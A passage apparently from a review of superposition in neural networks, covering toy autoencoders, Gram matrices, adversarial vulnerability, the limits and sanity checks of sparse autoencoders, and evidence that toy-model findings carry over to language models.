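Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold 12 features as antipodal pairs, which may explain why the change happens there. With fewer dimensions, the network uses neighboring features to help reconstruct each other, while with more it can use the ReLU to remove interference. The circle therefore reflects a shortage of dimensions as well as the structure of the data, and the same data can produce a different pattern in a wider network.

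The paper's main experiment used Wikipedia text. Each of its 10,000 features showed whether a particular word appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The words were the most frequent ones left after removing very common words such as prepositions, and training used about 1.6 million blocks. The features are known, as in synthetic data, but their correlations come from real text.

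Related words can help the network reconstruct a word, as the earlier "Christmas" example showed. The effect was stronger for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network barely reconstructed any of these words when it was the only word in the input, but their R² was above 0.5 on ordinary passages. Testing one feature at a time would have missed most of what the network could reconstruct.

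The months formed a circle in the hidden space, and "December" pointed in a similar direction to "Christmas". When all 12 months appeared together without "Christmas", their contributions to the "Christmas" output almost canceled out. Joint effects matter here because if only some of the months' entries were removed, the remaining contributions would no longer cancel as closely.

Prieto and colleagues then tested which words a linear decoder could recover. It recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though their directions overlapped. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in superposition but linearly recoverable. Another 4,073 required a non-linear decoder. The network therefore used both helpful overlap and filtering by the ReLU.

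Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, favors helpful overlap. A network that stores n features separately and filters out the interference needs a squared length of about 1 for each direction, or about n in total. The best linear solution in m dimensions needs a total of only m. With 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the linear solution needs 800 instead of about 10,000, so the average diagonal entry of its Gram matrix is 0.08. If it copied the data perfectly, the average word would supply only 8% of its own reconstruction, and overlaps would supply the rest.

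The trained networks were consistent with this argument. With 200 hidden dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The clusters appear in two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which show that related words are close but not that their overlap helps. The "Beatles" result is better evidence that it helps, since it compares the output with and without the surrounding words. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

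### Attacks on the input

An overlap that has little effect on ordinary data can have a large effect on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that lead a network to give a wrong answer. In the toy autoencoder, an attacker can change many features slightly so that their effects on one output add up. This works whether the overlaps are positive or negative, because the attacker can raise some inputs and lower others, even below zero, where they never fall in the training data.

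The strongest attack of a given length on the weighted sum for output i is an input change proportional to row i of G. It shifts that sum by its own length times the length of the row. If n unit-length directions form a tight frame in m dimensions, each row has a squared length of n/m. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the attack shifts the output by √5, or about 2.2, times as much as it could without overlap, and the squared error is five times larger. This increase comes from the 99 off-diagonal entries in the row, even though they may average only 0.2 in size.

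Elhage and colleagues tested attacks of this kind that changed the input by up to 10% of the average input length. They first tried to find the attacks by following gradients, but with very sparse inputs most outputs were zero and gave no gradient, so they calculated the attacks from G instead. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The calculation above suggests why, since n/m is also the number of features per dimension when all features are stored.

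Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They added noise to the inputs to make gradient attacks work better, and trained 30 networks with p between 1 and 0.1. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the networks used antipodal pairs. The number of features per dimension therefore does not determine vulnerability by itself, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters too.

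Changing p also changes the inputs under attack, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make networks trained on sparser data look less vulnerable, not more, because fewer of their outputs are on. They also trained networks on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the two networks whose Gram matrices they plotted, the average off-diagonal interference was about twice as high in the one trained without this method.

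Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar reduction in a brief earlier test, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input length to eliminate superposition completely.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop features that small changes can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer features to share the available dimensions. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Networks with adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90, networks with normal training dropped none.

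The result is clear, but the experiment's setup made it likely. At a sparsity of 0.90, the attack has a length of about 0.9, while a weak feature's value is never above 0.2. The attack's length is based on the average input length, which the strong features dominate, so the attack can easily overwhelm a weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds only 1/900 as much to the loss as dropping a strong one. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can remove weak features, but not that this explains the reduction in general. In Elimadi's first experiment, adversarial training made networks drop more features even though all the features had the same statistics, so differences in feature strength can't explain that result.

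Elimadi also reports that dropped features have more harmful overlaps than features the network keeps. This is weaker evidence because the calculation first rescales every direction to the same length, including those of dropped features, which were originally shorter than 0.01 and so caused almost no interference. The printed formula also uses WWᵀ, which compares hidden dimensions, instead of WᵀW, which compares features.

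In other networks, adversarial training can increase or reduce the number of features. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in image classifiers using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many rarely active components. For simple tasks and networks with plenty of capacity, adversarial training increased the estimated number while making the networks more robust, but the number fell for harder tasks or smaller networks.

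Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders on the image classifier ResNet18, and found that more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that other differences between the networks could explain the result. They conclude that overlapping directions can make small, controlled networks vulnerable, but that it is still unclear how much they do so in ordinary deep networks.

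## Does a structured Gram matrix show what the features are?

A Gram matrix has one row per feature, so plotting it requires a list of features. For the toy autoencoder, the experimenter sets this list by deciding how to generate the inputs. G then shows how the network stores the features on that list, but not whether a different list would describe the network just as well.

### One network, two Gram matrices

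Suppose two features are always active together, with values x_1 and x_2. We could instead describe each input by their scaled sum and difference:

s = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and d = (x_1 − x_2)/√2

Each pair of numbers determines the other, so neither description leaves anything out. Now take the blend from earlier sections, which has one hidden dimension and W = [0.71, 0.71]. Its hidden number is 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2, which is exactly s. In terms of s and d, the weights are therefore [1, 0]. These are the two Gram matrices:

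```
Using x_1 and x_2:     Using s and d:
 0.5   0.5              1   0
 0.5   0.5              0   0
```

We would read the first as two features that the network has merged, and the second as one feature stored at full strength and another dropped. The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] also changes, to [0, 1.41], so two features with an overlap of −1 become a single long direction that overlaps with nothing.

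In general, if x = Qu, where u holds the new coordinates and Q is a rotation, then h = WQu and the Gram matrix becomes QᵀGQ. Rotating the inputs therefore changes the entries of G but not its eigenvalues (1 and 0 for both versions of the blend), whereas rotating the hidden layer leaves G unchanged, as we saw earlier.

The two lists are not interchangeable during training, because the network has one output ReLU per listed feature and a ReLU can't produce a negative difference. Sparse data can also favor the original list. If the two features are independent and each is active 10% of the time, about 95% of the inputs that contain either feature contain only one. The original list describes such an input with one non-zero number, while the sum and difference need two. The original list loses this advantage if the features always occur together. If their values still vary independently, the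 lists differ more subtly, because x_1 doesn't help predict x_2, whereas the sum limits how large the difference can be.

### When an estimated list differs from the original

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on another network's hidden vectors to look for features without a list of them in advance. The SAE reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. The units that switch these directions on are called latents. Many SAEs minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents.

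Researchers have tested this on a toy autoencoder with four features and two hidden dimensions. Every input contained one of the features x_1 and x_2 and one of the features y_1 and y_2. The autoencoder stored x_1 opposite x_2, and y_1 opposite y_2 on a perpendicular axis, so G had the clean pattern of a square. But the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, each of which represented a pair of features, such as x_2 and y_1. When the two active values were always equal, only one of five SAEs found even one original feature. When the values were independent, the SAEs learned pairs even more consistently.

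The experimenter called this a failure, but a reader commented that it looked like a success. An SAE trains only on hidden vectors, and these don't show which four directions the experimenter had in mind. The experimenter accepted a similar criticism of the data with equal values, where every hidden vector lies on a diagonal.

We can check which list an activity penalty favors. The table gives the average total activity needed to reconstruct the hidden vectors exactly, assuming all directions have length 1 and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

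| Inputs | Original directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two active features with equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two active features with independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One active feature | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The diagonals need less activity whenever two features are active. With independent values, the original directions need less on average only when more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. PCA couldn't distinguish the two lists, because the hidden vectors vary equally in every direction. The Gram matrix couldn't either, because the four diagonals are also at right angles or opposite to one another, which gives the same square pattern.

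The penalty can also create overlap that the network doesn't have. Shi and colleagues describe an example from 2025 work by Chanin and co-authors. Two features have orthogonal directions, and the second is active only when the first is. Suppose 10% of inputs contain only the first feature and 10% contain both, always at value 1. A dictionary with the two true directions has an average total activity of 0.3. Another dictionary contains the first direction and the sum of both, scaled to length 1, and its first latent stays off when the second feature is present. It reconstructs every input just as well with an average total activity of 0.24, so the penalty favors it. Its two directions have a cosine of 0.71, so its Gram matrix would show strong overlap even though the features don't overlap.

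### When the network stores examples

Most of the toy experiments draw new inputs throughout training. In January 2023, Henighan and colleagues reported results from training the same network on a small, fixed set of examples. They used 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, and usually two hidden dimensions. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained for 50,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step.

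When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing examples, so a list of features was the wrong way to describe it. The Gram matrix of these hidden vectors is XᵀGX, where the columns of X are the training examples and G is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. XᵀGX can be perfectly regular even when G is not.

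This was possible because each example had about ten active features and two examples shared only 0.01 active features on average, so they hardly interfered as inputs. Scaling the examples to length 1 also made each one behave like an on/off feature that is never on at the same time as another. As we saw with the biases, any number of such features fit around a circle if their directions are long enough and their biases negative enough.

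With thousands of examples, the network switched to storing features. It arranged five of them as a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. At dataset sizes in between, neither plot showed a clear shape, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

In comments published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, but Jermyn's networks needed about 20,000 examples to reach the last stage, compared with 5,000 in the original. Neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied the sparsity and found that two-dimensional networks began storing features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the dataset. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The rule fitted less well in networks with more hidden dimensions.

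Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the hidden layer. The effect therefore isn't specific to one setup, although the dataset size at which it appears varies with the setup.

Features and examples can share a polygon. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The final pentagon had four features and the repeated example at its corners. A plot of only the features would show four corners and a gap. In some runs with 10,000 examples and no repeats, networks learned features and then lost them before training ended, so the correct list of features and examples to plot can change during a run.

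### Overlap that has little to do with space

Changing the loss can change how many features appear to fit. The network without a ReLU mentioned in the section on biases packed 100 features into two dimensions because its loss counted only the error on one chosen active feature. Suppose its feature directions had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle. If one feature were active at value 1, the output for that feature would be exactly 1, so this loss would be zero. But the outputs for its two neighbors would be 0.998 instead of 0. A loss that counted the errors on all the outputs would be 49, compared with 1 for a network that output only zeros.

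The same Gram matrix is therefore perfect under one loss and terrible under the other. The commenter who found this task unrealistically easy argued that a network has to store its features and also read them back with little interference. The experimenters agreed that choosing one output to score acts as a hidden non-linearity, but thought real networks might have an effective way to handle the interference. Even with this loss, interference limited the result. When other features were weakly active during training, the correct output was the largest for only 31 of the 100 features in their example.

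Features can also share a neuron by chance even when there is room for all of them, as in the work by Lecomte and co-authors mentioned in the first section. This is called incidental polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes their mathematical argument that a constant fraction of features share neurons this way. Shi and colleagues explain that noise or a penalty that favors sparse activity can then keep those features on the same neuron.

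If 100 features each settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 63% of them would collide, meaning they would share a neuron with another feature. With 1,000 neurons, about 9% still would. If two of these features pointed in opposite directions along one neuron, G would contain the same −1 that an antipodal pair produces in a network with too few dimensions. To tell a chance collision from a shortage of dimensions, we need to compare the number of stored features with the number of dimensions.

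Stopping training too early can have a similar effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy autoencoders with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features supply few gradients, so they take longer to separate. Training a network with enough dimensions for every feature is therefore a useful control for plots that show superposition in sparse data.

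### Can we recover the features from hidden vectors?

Estimating unknown features from a language model's hidden vectors is harder than reading features back when W is known. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it mathematically by assuming that the true directions form antipodal pairs or polygons. Their SAE had tied weights, no biases and no activity penalty. They derived a solution in which it learns the true directions and gives the features the values

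ReLU(WᵀWx)

These are also the outputs of the toy autoencoder without its biases, so the SAE has the same interference problem. In one of their examples, three features form a triangle and have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the right directions but returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two active features appear absent. Cui and colleagues show that this solution recovers the exact values when features are so sparse that only one is active at a time and no overlaps are positive.

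They also state that the solution is then unique, but reconstruction alone can't guarantee this. If four features form a square, a ReLU SAE with two perpendicular antipodal pairs can reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, whichever way we rotate the pairs. The original directions and the diagonals therefore both give zero error. Selecting one rotation requires a penalty or some other limit on the SAE's activity.

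Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on a larger scale. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When all features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variation in the hidden vectors but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched only three true directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

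When some features were far more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. The test was demanding because, by the rough formula for the critical width given earlier, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 101 dimensions. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the hidden vectors contained enough information to find the directions, so the other SAEs' good reconstructions were misleading.

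### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on language models, where nobody has a list of true features to compare with. They built three control versions, in which they:

- fixed the dictionary directions at their random starting values
- allowed each direction to move, but kept its cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher
- fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent

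The rest of each SAE trained normally. If the standard tests measured how well an SAE had learned the model's features, these versions should have scored far worse than ordinary SAEs. The differences were small:

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description of a latent predicts its activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named property from few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
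| Making targeted changes to the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores do not show that the learned directions are meaningless. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it. Two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like that of one model Korznikov and colleagues used. The second control could therefore learn a good deal, and its directions were "nearly random" only in the sense that they stayed fairly close to where they started.

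Shi and colleagues add that the comparison depends on the test. When a detector could use five latents instead of one, ordinary SAEs had a somewhat larger advantage, of 3.0–7.9%. The targeted-change test was informative at only one layer of one model. At another layer, and in a second model, ordinary SAEs and controls both scored near 0.5. They also cite 2025 work by Makelov and co-authors in which a language model had to work out which person a sentence refers to. Changing a few latents controlled the model's answers much less well when the dictionary was random. The controls therefore undermine particular scores but don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

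Human judgments about what a direction represents also need a control. In 2021 work by Bolukbasi and co-authors, people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in a language model. They found patterns in 80% of the tests that used one of the model's coordinates, 82% of those that used a random direction, and only 14% of those that used a random set of sentences. Finding a pattern is therefore little evidence that the model uses the direction.

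### A matching direction may never respond

Bal tested whether SAE latents with the right directions also respond to the right features. The toy autoencoder had 32 features and eight hidden dimensions, and it stored 22 features and dropped ten. Bal trained two SAEs on its hidden vectors, one good and one deliberately poor, with 128 latents each. For each stored feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign, and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then activated the feature alone and checked whether the latent responded.

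In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matching latents never responded. In the poor SAE, the closest latents for 17 of the 22 features never responded. Only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so Bal is wrong to summarize them as up to 77% of the features that pass the matching test. After Bal made the code fully reproducible and reran the test, the poor SAE had 18 matches, and three of the matching latents never responded. The good SAE's result did not change.

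The Gram matrix explains the good SAE's two failures, each of which involves an antipodal pair. For example, features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998, and Bal matched both to the same latent. Because latents can't be negative, this latent responds to feature 1 and never to feature 8. Forcing the latent to a negative value still raises the output for feature 8, so its direction can be used to change feature 8 but not to detect it.

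Bal concludes that better training can't remove this problem, but the matching method may be part of the cause. The SAE had 128 latents for 22 features. If it reconstructed inputs that contained only feature 8, some other latent must have responded to them. That latent may have pointed in the right direction with a slightly lower cosine. Looking for the best match with the correct sign would test this.

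Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matched latents never responded, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. A single latent was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal estimated the concept directions from small sets of example sentences, so this could reflect poor estimates as well as something about the SAE.

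### Six claims about a feature

Because tests like these measure different things, Shi and colleagues divide claims about features into six levels:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The hidden vector contains some information about the feature. |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can recover the feature's value accurately. |
| 3. Identification | The feature's direction can be found from hidden vectors alone, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale. |
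| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its hidden vectors. |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes the model's behavior in the way claimed. |
| 6. Mechanism | The explanation correctly predicts results that researchers did not use to build it. |

Meeting a higher level doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. An SAE can reconstruct hidden vectors well enough for level 4 and still have the wrong directions, as in the square example.

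In the toy autoencoder, G and the biases determine every output. We can use them to calculate how accurately the network recovers each listed feature and how changing one affects the outputs. But these calculations provide no evidence at level 3, because the experimenter supplied the list of features and W was known from the start. Researchers who study a language model have to start again at this level.

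The definition of level 3 also needs care when features are in superposition, because it treats a direction and its opposite as the same answer. The two features of an antipodal pair differ only in sign, and Bal's results show that the sign can determine whether a latent detects a feature.

### What carries over to language models?

Researchers can study feature directions in a language model's output layer without estimating them, because the layer has one known direction for each token (a word or part of a word). Usually, tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues treated these tokens as features and tested whether language models behave like toy networks.

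In toy networks whose features had different frequencies, adjusting the optimizer produced weak or strong superposition. With weak superposition, a network stored only the most common features. If frequency fell with rank i as i^(−α), the loss fell with the width m roughly as m^(−(α−1)). With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13% with weak superposition and 50% with strong superposition.

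Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models. The measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47%. Token frequencies had an α of about 1, and under weak superposition the loss would then show almost no improvement with width. The output layers also represented far more tokens than they had dimensions. This is the best quantitative evidence here that a result from the toy network also holds in language models.

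The match between the toy network and language models supports a statistical similarity, but it doesn't show that language models contain the polygons or the exact solutions. Random directions in m dimensions also have squared overlaps that average 1/m, so this part of the match doesn't require any particular arrangement. The toy network has no transformer layers, copies its input instead of predicting the next token, and uses a different loss, although Liu and colleagues argue that the different loss doesn't affect the scaling. Larger models in a family are usually deeper as well as wider, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to width alone. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers, where researchers most often use SAEs to look for unknown features.

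There is some evidence of superposition inside the layers too. Shi and colleagues describe 2023 work by Gurnee and co-authors, who found neurons in early layers that responded to particular compound words and to unrelated phrases. Adding the activity of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test. We would expect this if features shared neurons, but Gurnee and co-authors did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

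Estimated features can also be useful before anyone has shown that they are the right ones. Shi and colleagues report a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. Adding a harmful intention to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48.1%. When the researchers steered negatively on one latent associated with refusals, accuracy rose to 93%. This is evidence of causal use on these questions (level 5), although the researchers did not test broadly for side effects.

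Researchers have also found regular shapes in language models. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and co-authors found days and months arranged in circles. In two models, replacing only the part of the hidden vector that contained the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole vector, so the circle matters to the models' answers. The circle could be a single two-dimensional feature for the position in the week or year, or it could be a set of related features, one for each day or month. The shape alone doesn't show which, because Prieto and colleagues' toy network also arranged 12 separate features in a circle when it had too few dimensions.
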